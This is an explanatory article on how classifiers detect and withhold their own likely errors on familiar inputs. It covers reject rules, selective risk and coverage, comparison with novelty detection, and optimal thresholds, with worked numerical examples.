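# Misclassification detection and selective prediction for in-distribution errors

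## What a reject option does with a model's ordinary errors

Misclassification detection is the task of identifying, while a trained model is running, which of its predictions are probably wrong. Selective prediction uses that judgment to withhold the doubtful predictions and pass those inputs to something else. Both address the errors a model makes even when it works as designed on the kind of input its developers had in mind. A model that reads chest X-rays with 95% accuracy mislabels one film in twenty, and the wrong label looks no different from the correct ones. The idea of letting a machine decline to answer goes back to character recognition in the 1950s, when C. K. Chow developed what is now called Chow's rule for deciding when refusing to classify a character does less harm than guessing.

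### Why errors remain on familiar inputs

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier computes a raw score z for every label. Its last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by dividing each label's exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all labels. The label with the largest number is the prediction. A digit classifier shown a hurried handwritten 4 might put 0.70 on "4", 0.28 on "9" and 0.02 on the other digits combined.

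The 0.70 means a 70% chance of being right only if the model has good calibration, meaning that its confidence scores match how often it is right. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that a reject rule needs only good ranking, where correct predictions score higher than wrong ones, whatever the scores themselves are.

Developers fit a classifier to labeled examples and then measure its accuracy on new ones. They usually assume that the training examples, the test examples and the inputs that arrive in use are all independent draws from the same probability distribution. An in-distribution error is a wrong prediction on an input for which this assumption holds. The assumption fails for a photograph of a dog submitted to an X-ray classifier, and detecting such inputs is the job of novelty detection.

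More training data removes only some in-distribution errors. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes two situations where it doesn't help. One is overlap between the classes. Some people's 4s look just like other people's 9s, and no amount of training data will let a classifier determine which digit the writer of an ambiguous one meant. Even the best possible classifier makes some errors here, and its error rate is the Bayes error of the task.

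The Bayes error depends on what the inputs contain as well as on the world. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) discusses the example of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Its original labels behave like judgments that people made on the full-size pictures. When annotators later labeled the shrunken pictures, the labels became more uncertain, because shrinking a picture removes detail that would have made its class clear. Hendrickx and colleagues similarly note that classes sometimes overlap because nobody recorded the measurement that separates them.

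The survey's other situation is a model too simple for its task. If the true boundary between two classes is curved and the classifier can draw only straight lines, it will be wrong in the same places however long it trains. A more flexible model could fix this, but it takes more computation, usually needs more data, and can fit chance patterns in the training set.

Finite data is the one source of error that more examples reduce. Where training examples are sparse, the classifier has little information to learn from. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) add in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that small samples cause a second problem, because developers also use a finite sample to evaluate the system and to choose the point at which it starts rejecting.

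Wrong labels in a training set teach the classifier mistakes, and wrong labels in a test set can make a correct prediction count as an error. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports a search of ten popular datasets, in which an algorithm picked out suspicious test labels and people then checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 inputs would have 330 wrong labels, which is a lot compared with a classifier's 500 measured errors. Some of the errors that a detector appears to miss may therefore be correct predictions scored against wrong labels.

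Errors from some of these sources are probably easier to detect from the model's own output than others. A network that has learned where two classes overlap tends to split its softmax probability between them, as in the 0.70 and 0.28 above. A network too simple for its task may assign a probability of 0.99 to the wrong class.

### Accepting some predictions and withholding others

A selective classifier is a classifier paired with a rule that accepts or rejects each of its predictions. In the notation of Rabanser and Papernot, the pair is (h, g). The classifier h produces a label, the function g produces a confidence score, and a threshold τ turns the score into a decision:

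- output h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ;
- otherwise reject x.

The simplest choice for g is the largest softmax probability. With τ at 0.8, the system rejects the digit above because it scores only 0.70. Adding such a rule to a finished classifier doesn't change the mistakes the classifier makes. The rule only determines which predictions the system accepts. Developers choose an operating point when they fix τ for deployment.

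When a model rejects an input, something else has to handle it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives several examples: a radiologist looks at the tumor the diagnostic model was unsure about, a human analyst decides the borderline loan, a more powerful model takes over, or a car in dense fog slows down or stops. These fallbacks differ a great deal in the time and money they take and in how reliable they are. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a driving network that disengages and alerts the human driver, who is "hopefully not sleeping at that time". Rejection only withholds a wrong prediction, so the fallback has to supply the right one.

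### One example, five numbers

Suppose a classifier processes 10,000 inputs and gets 500 of them wrong. Its reject rule withholds 1,000 predictions, and 350 of those are errors. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, sort the predictions of any such system into four groups, according to whether each is right and whether the rule lets it through:

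| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 8,850 | 650 | 9,500 |
| Wrong | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The 150 predictions that are wrong and accepted are silent failures. Five measures follow from the table:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | accepted ÷ all inputs | 9,000/10,000 = 90% |
| Selective risk | accepted errors ÷ accepted | 150/9,000 = 1.67% |
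| Silent failure rate | accepted errors ÷ all inputs | 150/10,000 = 1.5% |
| Error detection rate | rejected errors ÷ all errors | 350/500 = 70% |
| False rejection rate | rejected correct predictions ÷ all correct predictions | 650/9,500 = 6.8% |

Selective risk and the silent failure rate have the same numerator and are easy to confuse. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) distinguish them in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, where they call the silent failure rate generalized risk. Selective risk is the probability that a prediction is wrong given that the rule accepted it, so it applies to a patient whose result has already been accepted. The silent failure rate is the probability that the prediction for an incoming case will be both wrong and accepted. A hospital needs this rate to estimate how many undetected errors to expect among next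 year's patients.

The silent failure rate equals selective risk times coverage (1.67% × 90%). It also equals the classifier's overall error rate times the share of errors that the rule misses (5% × 30%).

If the system in the example instead rejected 1,000 inputs at random, it would catch about 50 of the 500 errors. Coverage would still be 90%, and selective risk would be 5%, the same as with no rejection. The error detection rate and the false rejection rate would both be 10%. But the silent failure rate would fall from 5% to 4.5% because the system answers less often, and rejecting every input would bring it to zero. A low silent failure rate therefore means little unless coverage is reported with it.

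The rule in the example does better than that baseline, since errors make up 35% of what it rejects, compared with 5% of the inputs overall. Whoever handles the rejected cases may still find the job tedious, because 65% of the withheld predictions were right.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. Silent failures can only decrease or stay the same, while false rejections can only increase or stay the same. Selective risk usually falls too, but it can rise if the newly rejected predictions are correct more often than those still accepted. Researchers often compare methods using summary measures over all thresholds, but a deployed system runs at one threshold, so its users get the performance described by the five numbers at that threshold.

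The example's figures are invented, but real results are similar. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained an image network that reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At one threshold on the largest softmax output, the network accepted about 85% of the test images and misclassified 1.5% of those. The threshold therefore caught roughly four in five errors and withheld a little over 15% of the images.

The error detection rate can mislead when used to compare systems, because it takes each classifier's errors as given. Suppose a second classifier gets 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs wrong, and its reject rule catches 800 of those errors. Its error detection rate is 80%, better than the 70% above, yet it lets through 200 silent failures where the first system let through 150. A third classifier that made only 140 errors would have fewer silent failures than either, even with no reject option. For this reason,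 Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that preventing errors and detecting them should be evaluated together. Some confidence scores require changes to how the classifier is trained. If a change makes the classifier worse, the additional errors may be easy to detect, which would make the confidence score look better.

### Why it matters that someone notices

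Safety engineers had terms for unnoticed failures long before machine learning needed them. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each part of a system can fail and record the likely cause of each failure, its consequences and how anyone would find out. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a US military standard, defines a detection mechanism as the means by which an operator discovers a failure in normal operation, or a maintenance crew discovers it through a diagnostic check. If an operator has no such means, the failure is undetectable, and the analyst must also consider a second failure that could combine with it to cause a catastrophe. Hidden failures matter because nobody knows to repair them or work around them, so people keep relying on the failed part.

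That standard explicitly excludes software, but NASA's guidance for software engineers applies the same method to it. For each failure mode, the analyst identifies a detection method and a compensating provision, which is a design feature or operator action that limits the damage. If the failure isn't hazardous, the project may accept the risk instead. In a reject option, the threshold is the detection method and the fallback is the compensating provision.

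Many analyses quantify this. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applies the method to image generators, uses a common scheme that scores severity, likelihood of occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, where 10 means detection is least likely. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) analyzes a system that looks for lesions in cancer patients' PET/CT scans. A lesion-detection error gets 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10, the worst possible score, for detection. Feeding the system an MR image by mistake gets only 3 for detection, because the output would look obviously faulty. The error on an ordinary scan is harder to notice because its output looks like any other result.

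Analysts commonly multiply the three scores into a risk priority number, here 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. If a reject option justified lowering the detection score from 10 to 5, the product would halve, even though the lesion model would be as error-prone as before. This makes it attractive to count a reject option as a detection control, a measure credited with noticing a failure before it causes harm, but it is also a reason to be strict about the evidence. Some automotive analyses use two separate ratings. In ReliaSoft's *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response (FMEA-MSR)*, a help page for analysis software, the "detection" rating covers the chance of finding a cause of failure before release, and the "monitoring" rating covers the chance of finding it in operation. A reject option works in operation, so it would affect the monitoring rating in that scheme.

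There is some evidence that deployed AI systems often lack working alarms. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examines 36 publicly documented AI incidents and finds that in 19 of them (53%) no monitoring alert fired, and people found out through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The paper counts whole incidents rather than single predictions, so the 53% isn't comparable with a silent failure rate. The sample also leaves out incidents that nobody discovered, so the figure is more likely too low than too high.

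The rule in the example splits one failure mode into two. The 350 rejected errors are failures with a detection mechanism, and what happens next depends on the fallback. The other 150 score above the threshold and reach the user, so the analyst still has to assume that nobody knows they are wrong.

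## How detecting errors differs from detecting novel inputs

Even a perfect novelty detector would not catch any of the 150 silent failures left over in that example. All 10,000 inputs came from the training distribution, so the detector would accept every one, including the 500 that the classifier gets wrong.

### Four cases and three tasks

An input can be familiar or novel, and the prediction can be right or wrong. The table shows the four combinations for an imaginary traffic-sign classifier trained on sharp photographs. The last three columns give the ideal decision for each of three tasks.

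| Input | Prediction | Example | Novelty detection | Misclassification detection | Out-of-model-scope detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | Right | A sharp stop sign, read as "stop" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Familiar | Wrong | A sharp 30 sign, read as "80" | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Novel | Right | A blurred stop sign, read as "stop" | Reject | Not covered | Accept |
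| Novel | Wrong | A type of sign the classifier has no label for, read as "yield" | Reject | Not covered | Reject |

Misclassification detection in the strict sense covers only familiar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, extend it to all inputs under the name out-of-model-scope detection. They define the scope of a classifier f as the set of inputs it labels correctly:

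D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true label. A perfect detector accepts everything inside the scope and rejects everything outside it. Other papers call the same task failure detection. The scope belongs to one particular model. If a developer trains a second network on the same data, it will probably make different mistakes and need a different detector. The ideal novelty detector would stay the same, because it depends only on the training data.

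An alarm on the misread 30 sign counts as a false alarm in novelty detection, but it prevents an error. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) therefore score every alarm twice, once for detecting novelty and once for preventing a wrong output.

The two tasks can also treat the blurred sign differently, depending on what counts as novel. The sign without a label is an example of semantic shift, in which the true class is missing from the classifier's list, so any prediction is wrong. The blurred sign is an example of covariate shift, in which the picture changes but the correct label doesn't. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers use "out-of-distribution" to mean new classes. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes several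 conventions for covariate shift. Some studies count all such inputs as familiar, some count them all as novel, and others divide them, for instance by whether the model classifies them correctly.

No natural boundary separates novel inputs from familiar ones, so anyone who wants to call an altered image novel has to choose a cutoff. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs step by step, their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%.

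### Rejecting for ambiguity and rejecting for novelty

Hendrickx and colleagues sort rejections by their cause. Ambiguity rejection is for regions where the classifier can't identify the right label, because the classes overlap or the model is too simple. Novelty rejection is for inputs too unlike the training examples, which may occur because a sensor broke, conditions changed since training, or somebody built the input to fool the model.

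The reason for rejecting an input affects the design of the rejection rule. A novelty detector only has to compare the input with the training data, so it can filter inputs before they reach the classifier. Such a filter works with any classifier and avoids running it on rejected inputs. But the filter has no information about the classifier's mistakes, so developers typically use it only for novelty. A rule that rejects ambiguous inputs needs information from the classifier itself, such as the probabilities of 0.70 and 0.28 for the hurried handwritten 4.

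The best fallback may differ too. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) imagine a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If the image shows an implant, which is rare in the training data, a human expert can label it and the developers can train on it later. If the image is ordinary but doesn't contain enough information, the system can report a probability, and the patient can decide whether to have further tests. If somebody uploads a picture that isn't an ultrasound, the system should refuse to predict and raise an alarm.

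### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Suppose that a share π of all inputs is novel, and that the classifier is wrong on a share q of the novel inputs and a share e of the familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector rejects all the novel inputs and nothing else, so

error detection rate = πq / (πq + (1 − π)e).

For new classes q is 1, because every prediction is wrong. If e is 5%, as in the earlier example, the formula gives:

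| Share of inputs from new classes | Share of errors caught |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0% | 0% |

The detector is perfect in every row, and only the mix of inputs changes.

Guérin and colleagues tried this with real classifiers, using CIFAR-10, the hundred-class CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) as familiar data. They combined the test images of each with nine shifted sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained the test images after brightening, blurring or pixelating, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause mistakes. Testing these 27 combinations on two network designs gave 54 trials. The researchers knew which images were novel, so they could simulate a perfect detector and count the errors it would catch.

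For new classes, the simulated detector's median error detection rate was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of those trials. It discarded no correct predictions in those trials, because a classifier can't be right about a class it has no label for. On the other shifts, it caught a smaller share of the errors and discarded many correct predictions.

The 0.93 figure depends on how the trials mixed their data. Each trial paired a familiar test set with one shifted set, and the ratio between them need not match what a deployed system would encounter. If new classes are rarer in use than in these trials, even a detector that finds every new-class input will catch a smaller share of the errors.

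The same team compared six real detectors and found that their ranking changed with the task. The task also affects how to build a detector. Developers usually fit one to the whole training set, treating every image in it as safe. This makes sense for detecting novel inputs, but the network may misclassify some of those images. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When the researchers left misclassified images out, one detector's average error detection rate rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no increase in the share of false alarms.

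### Uncertainty about the label

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that an ordinary classifier is a good basis for a novelty detector. Many detectors use the classifier's output scores, which indicate its uncertainty about which of its labels to assign. Others measure how far the input's features, the numbers in the classifier's next-to-last layer that summarize the input, lie from the features of training examples. The paper argues that neither quantity indicates whether the input came from a different distribution.

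In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats', since training had never required the network to distinguish the two. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the training classes relative to how spread out they are, reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input that should pass gets a better score than a randomly chosen one that shouldn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

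Familiar inputs can also produce uncertain predictions. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show several objects, so more than one label fits, and a network trained on ImageNet is rightly uncertain about them. Output-based detectors separated these pictures from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which aren't an ImageNet class, produced no more uncertainty than familiar images did.

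Li, Lu and colleagues also examine the usual remedies. Developers can train the network to give low-confidence predictions on example outliers, but in their test this cut accuracy on shifted images of known classes by over 10%. Adding an "anything else" class works only if the outliers in training resemble the later ones. Developers can also train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of novelty. But this disagreement measures uncertainty caused by limited data, and that uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates, even though novel inputs still exist.

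I find no comparable problem for in-distribution errors in this argument.

Uncertainty about the label is the right signal for rejecting in-distribution errors. If a photograph has two plausible labels, flagging it as novel would be a false alarm, but withholding the prediction is reasonable. Neither a novelty score nor an uncertainty score would catch a clear error made with high confidence, such as labeling a dog as a cat.

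A score that is better at detecting novel inputs can be worse at detecting errors. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) compared the largest softmax probability with Max-Logit, the largest raw output before the softmax. Max-Logit was slightly better at separating ImageNet pictures from pictures of new classes, with an average AUROC of 0.805 against 0.798, but it was worse at separating correct predictions from all wrong ones, at 0.841 against 0.869.

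Max-Logit improved novelty detection by ranking misclassified ImageNet pictures higher, not by ranking new-class pictures lower, so it also let more errors through. On familiar pictures alone, the softmax score separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.777 for Max-Logit. Jaeger and colleagues had also found that newer novelty scores were no better than the softmax baseline at catching failures.

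### Using two thresholds

Systems also encounter novel inputs, and one that detects only errors on familiar inputs will miss them. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give the example of a fire detector that must recognize real smoke without raising an alarm over fog or steam. They argue that testing error detection and novelty detection separately can mislead developers who need both. Of two networks they trained on CIFAR-100, the one better at flagging handwritten digits as novel was worse at ranking its own errors.

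Their proposal is to use two scores, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an input x only if

s_OOD(x) ≥ τ_OOD and s_ID(x) ≥ τ_ID.

The first score is higher for inputs that seem familiar, and the second is higher for predictions that are likely to be right. In the experiments, the first score came from various novelty detectors, and the second was always the largest softmax probability.

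The paper introduces two measures for such a system. Let A be the number of accepted inputs, F the number of familiar inputs, and T the number of familiar inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. Precision is T/A, recall is T/F, and their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 2T/(A + F). DS-F1 is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves. DS-AURC covers the whole range of thresholds. For each possible share of accepted familiar inputs, it takes the lowest selective risk that any pair of thresholds allows, counting every accepted novel input as an error. It then averages these risks, so a lower DS-AURC is better.

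On CIFAR-100, the second score helped mainly when the novel images, such as digits or textures, were very different from the familiar ones. For these images, the best second score raised DS-F1 from 57.0% with the softmax score alone to 59.2%. For more similar images, such as the CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised DS-F1 only from 67.4% to 67.7%. The best second score also lowered DS-AURC from 0.368 to 0.313 for the very different images, but only from 0.203 to 0.196 for the more similar ones.

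The example of dogs and cats suggests why. A network may confidently label a digit whose features are far from those of any training photograph, and in that case a feature-based score adds information. But a novel input close to a familiar class can share its features, and then the confidence score and the feature-based score both fail.

Adding a second threshold can't lower DS-F1, because setting it low enough to accept everything restores the single-score rule. However, DS-F1 is computed with thresholds chosen using the test labels. In a more realistic trial, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the novel data and kept them when handwritten digits replaced CIFAR-10. Two thresholds gave an F1 of 26.0%, against 24.4% and 24.9% for the single scores. The best pair in hindsight would have given 31.9%, so the poorly fitting thresholds lowered F1 by more than the second score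 raised it. Rules with statistical guarantees also have problems when conditions change.

### A blurred sign and an ambiguous digit

A novelty detector that treats blur as novel should reject the blurred stop sign, but an out-of-model-scope detector should accept it because the classifier reads it correctly. Li, Lu and colleagues lean toward accepting it, since many applications need models that handle mild covariate shifts. With two thresholds, the sign must pass both tests, so adding the novelty threshold can only make rejection more likely. If the test set labels blurred signs as novel, DS-AURC counts the correct reading as an error.

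Novelty detectors can reject many correct predictions. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it rejected 75% of new-class images, then counted the correct predictions it discarded. The softmax score discarded 18% of them on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 53.6% on corrupted copies. ViM, a detector that combines features with raw outputs, discarded 22.2% and 85.3%. Part of this sensitivity to corruption doesn't come from learning, since the detectors tended to rank blurry pictures as novel and noisy ones as familiar even on untrained networks.

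There is still a case for rejecting the sign. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to ones that make the task impossible, and argues that models shouldn't be expected to handle them all. Out-of-model-scope detection judges each prediction after the fact, but a developer has to choose a rule in advance for all signs that blurry. If the classifier misreads four in ten of them, it may be sensible to withhold this prediction even though it is correct. The softmax score may also fail to identify the correct readings, since *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that covariate shifts make it much harder to separate correct from incorrect predictions within the known classes.

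A sharp image of a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is familiar, so a novelty detector should accept it, but the classifier will be right only about half the time. Taken literally, out-of-model-scope detection means rejecting the image only when the writer did not mean the digit the classifier predicted, which no detector can determine from the image. A practical rule can reject the image only because the risk of error is high.

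Weiss and colleagues tested detectors on ambiguous digits, generated to blend two classes. They included similar digits in the training data so that the test digits would be ambiguous without being novel. On average, their networks chose the correct label for 53% of these digits, but had it among their top two for 98%. Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels, separated the ambiguous digits from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.97. It reached only 0.79 on pictures of clothing, which have no valid label in a digit classifier. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 0.98 on the clothing but 0.31 on the ambiguous digits, because it tended to rank them as more typical than ordinary digits.

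The two-threshold rule should work well here, because a low softmax probability is enough to reject the digit. But a rejected image isn't necessarily ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 images with the highest entropy among the 10,000 in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, and found only 18 that were potentially ambiguous. Some of the others weren't valid digits, and some were clear digits that the network was unsure about.

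## The best possible reject rule and what keeps real ones from it

How much doubt justifies withholding a prediction depends on the costs of a mistake and a human review. Suppose a wrong label that reaches the user costs 100, a review costs 5 and a correct label costs nothing.

### Chow's rule

Let r(x) be the probability that the classifier's prediction on input x is wrong. Accepting the prediction has an expected cost of 100 × r(x), while rejecting it costs 5. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

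100 × r(x) > 5, that is, when r(x) > 5%.

This is Chow's rule. For other costs, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the ratio that sets the threshold,

(w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c),

where w_r, w_e and w_c are the costs of rejecting, of being wrong and of being right.

The cost of rejecting has to include the fallback's own mistakes. If the reviewer mislabels 2% of cases, a rejection costs 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7, and the threshold rises to 7%. If reviewers also make more mistakes on the inputs that the classifier tends to get wrong, the cost of rejecting varies by input, and a single threshold on r(x) is no longer optimal. A single threshold is also not optimal if some mistakes are worse than others. If missing a tumor costs 1,000 and rejecting costs 5, the system should accept the label "healthy" only when the probability of a tumor is below 0.5%.

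The earlier example had a classifier that made 500 errors on 10,000 inputs. Suppose those inputs fall into four groups, and that nothing in an input reveals more about its chance of error than its group does:

| Group | Inputs | Chance of error | Expected errors | Expected cost of accepting one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7,000 | 0.5% | 35 | 0.5 |
| B | 1,500 | 3% | 45 | 3 |
| C | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 8 |
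| D | 500 | 68% | 340 | 68 |

Chow's rule accepts A and B and rejects C and D. The 80 expected errors among the accepted cases cost 100 each and the 1,500 reviews cost 5 each, for an expected total of 15,500. Accepting everything and reviewing everything would each cost 50,000, and rejecting only D would cost 18,500.

The first reviews prevent the most errors. Reviewing group D stops 340 errors with 500 reviews, but adding group C takes 1,000 more reviews to stop another 80. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that the silent failure rate can be calculated from the reject rates at different thresholds. If lowering the threshold t slightly raises the reject rate by dR, the newly rejected inputs each have an error probability of about t, so the silent failure rate falls by about t × dR. Adding up these steps gives the silent failure rate at any threshold.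 *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes that the lower the desired error rate, the more inputs must therefore be rejected to reduce it further by the same amount.

Counting rejections doesn't require labels, so a developer who knew the exact error probabilities could measure the error rate on unlabeled inputs. In practice, developers have only estimates.

### Fixing the coverage or the risk instead

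Many developers can't quantify how bad an error is. A hospital may instead know how many scans its radiologists can review, which fixes the coverage. It then wants the lowest selective risk at that coverage. Or a regulator may set a maximum selective risk, and the developer wants the highest coverage that stays within it.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) prove in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that these two problems and Chow's cost problem have the same kind of solution, which ranks inputs by r(x) and accepts them from the lowest upward. Franc and Prusa's earlier paper, *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, proved this for the cost and maximum-risk versions and gave a formula relating the rejection cost to the target risk.

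A swap shows why the ranking is the same. Suppose a rule accepts an input with an 8% chance of error and rejects one with a 3% chance. Exchanging the two leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the risk, so the original rule wasn't optimal. The three problems differ only in where they stop along the ranking:

| Requirement | Best rule in the example | Coverage | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
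| An error costs 100, a review 5 | Accept A and B | 85% | 0.94% |
| Coverage of at least 90% | Accept A, B and half of C | 90% | 1.33% |
| Selective risk of at most 1% | Accept A, B and 7.1% of C | 85.7% | 1% |

The last two rules have to split group C, whose inputs all have the same r(x). The optimal rule accepts each of them at random with a fixed probability. For the 1% limit, groups A and B contain 80 expected errors, and the limit allows 85. Each accepted input from C adds 0.08 expected errors and raises the number allowed by 0.01, so it uses up 0.07 of the remaining 5. That leaves room for about 71 of the 1,000 inputs in C. Without randomization, the developer would have to stop at 85% coverage. The cost version doesn't need randomization, because accepting and rejecting cost the same when r(x) equals the threshold.

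Exact ties are uncommon when scores have many decimal places, but they become common if the system rounds its scores or if the computer stores a network's probability as exactly 1 for thousands of inputs.

### The perfect-ordering curve

Researchers often compare real rules with an even better one, an imaginary oracle that knows which individual predictions are right. It accepts all the correct predictions before any wrong ones. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, the accuracy among accepted predictions at coverage c is

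- 1, if c ≤ a;
- a/c, if c > a.

With a = 95%, the oracle makes no mistakes up to 95% coverage. At 98% coverage it has to accept some wrong predictions, and its accuracy is 0.95/0.98, or 96.9%.

Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between this curve and a real rule's accuracy the selective classification gap. The reject rule in the earlier example accepted 9,000 predictions, of which 150 were wrong. Its accuracy was 98.33%, so its gap at 90% coverage was 1.67 percentage points.

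No reject rule that works from the input could close this gap completely. The best rule based on r(x) accepts A, B and half of C, and still lets through 120 errors on average. Its accuracy is 98.67%. The gap therefore splits exactly into two parts:

gap = (perfect-ordering accuracy − accuracy of the best ranking by r(x)) + (accuracy of the best ranking by r(x) − accuracy of the real rule).

In the example this is 1.67 = 1.33 + 0.33, up to rounding, or 150 errors = 120 + 30. Even the best score computed from the input could remove only the second part, which is the regret from ranking inputs wrongly.

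The first part exists only because the input doesn't fully determine the label. If it did, every prediction would be either certainly right or certainly wrong, so r(x) would always be 0 or 1 and ranking by it would reproduce the perfect curve, even for a bad classifier. For example, a straight-line classifier on such a task with a curved boundary would make errors that an ideal score could find, so its whole gap would be ranking regret. But finding them might require a second model that solves the task better, and it would then make more sense to use that model's predictions.

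Like the Bayes error, the first part can shrink if the inputs contain more information.

### Five sources of loss

Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap more finely. They name five sources of loss: noise in the labels themselves, a model too limited for the task, wrong ranking, chance variation in a finite sample, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changed conditions. Their theorem bounds the gap by a sum of such terms. Rabanser defines the first three in his thesis for a task with labels 0 and 1. Let η(x) be the true probability that the label is 1, and η_h(x) the probability that classifier h is right. The averages are over accepted inputs:

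- Bayes noise: the average of 1 − max(η, 1 − η), the error rate of the best possible classifier;
- approximation error: the average of |η_h − η|;
- ranking error: the ranking regret described above.

The fourth term shrinks with the square root of the number of test inputs, so halving it takes four times as many.

The printed bound is wrong because the approximation term doesn't measure what its name suggests. For example, if the true probability of 1 is 0.1 for every input, a classifier that always outputs 1 is right 10% of the time, so η_h and η are both 0.1 and the approximation error is zero. The ranking error is also zero, because all inputs are equally risky. The Bayes noise is 0.1, which makes the bound 0.1. But at 10% coverage the perfect-ordering accuracy is 1 and the classifier's accuracy is 0.1, so the gap is 0.9. The approximation term can also be large for the best possible classifier,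 which in this task always outputs 0 and has an approximation error of |0.9 − 0.1| = 0.8.

Comparing η_h with max(η, 1 − η), the best classifier's chance of being right, repairs the bound. In the first case, the approximation error then becomes 0.8 and the bound 0.9, equal to the gap. However, the first two terms now always add up to the selective risk. The gap can never exceed the selective risk, because the perfect curve never exceeds 1, so the bound holds even without the ranking term. The five sources are still a useful checklist of things to improve, but adding them up doesn't show how much each contributes, whereas the two-part split adds up exactly.

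The experiments don't depend on the bound. Rabanser and Papernot studied noise by generating points in two interlocking crescents, one per class, and scattering them more and more widely until the classes overlapped. The rule's accuracy fell across the coverage range. It also fell on CIFAR photographs when they tested only the images with the noisiest human labels. They studied capacity by fitting the crescents with models ranging from a straight-line classifier to a small neural network. The more flexible models came closer to the perfect curve.

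On CIFAR-100, the average gap over all coverages, known as excess AURC, was 0.086 for a small network, 0.033 for the larger ResNet-18, and 0.031 for the still larger WideResNet-50. Some of this improvement probably comes from higher accuracy alone. When a score ranks inputs at random, the average gap is −a ln(a), where a is the classifier's accuracy, so it falls from 0.35 at 50% accuracy to 0.18 at 80%. The comparison therefore shows that larger networks make better selective classifiers, but not how much better they rank their errors.

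### Ranking and calibration

A perfectly calibrated score can be useless for ranking. If the classifier in the example reported 95% confidence for every input, its confidence would match its accuracy, but the score would give no reason to reject one input before another.

Developers often improve calibration after training by passing every score through a fixed function. If the function is strictly increasing, it can't change which inputs the system rejects at a given coverage. The 1,000 inputs with the lowest scores before the change still have the lowest scores after it, and only the threshold's value changes. A function with flat stretches can make rejection worse because it gives different scores the same value and loses the order among them.

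The most common method, temperature scaling, is a partial exception. It divides all of a network's raw scores by the same number T before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. The predicted label stays the same, but the order of two inputs can change, because the largest probability also depends on how the rest is spread:

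| Input | Probabilities at T = 1 | Largest at T = 1 | Largest at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Second | 0.55, 0.449, 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

At T = 1 the system would reject the second input before the first, and at T = 2 the order would reverse. This can't happen with only two labels, because the larger probability determines the smaller.

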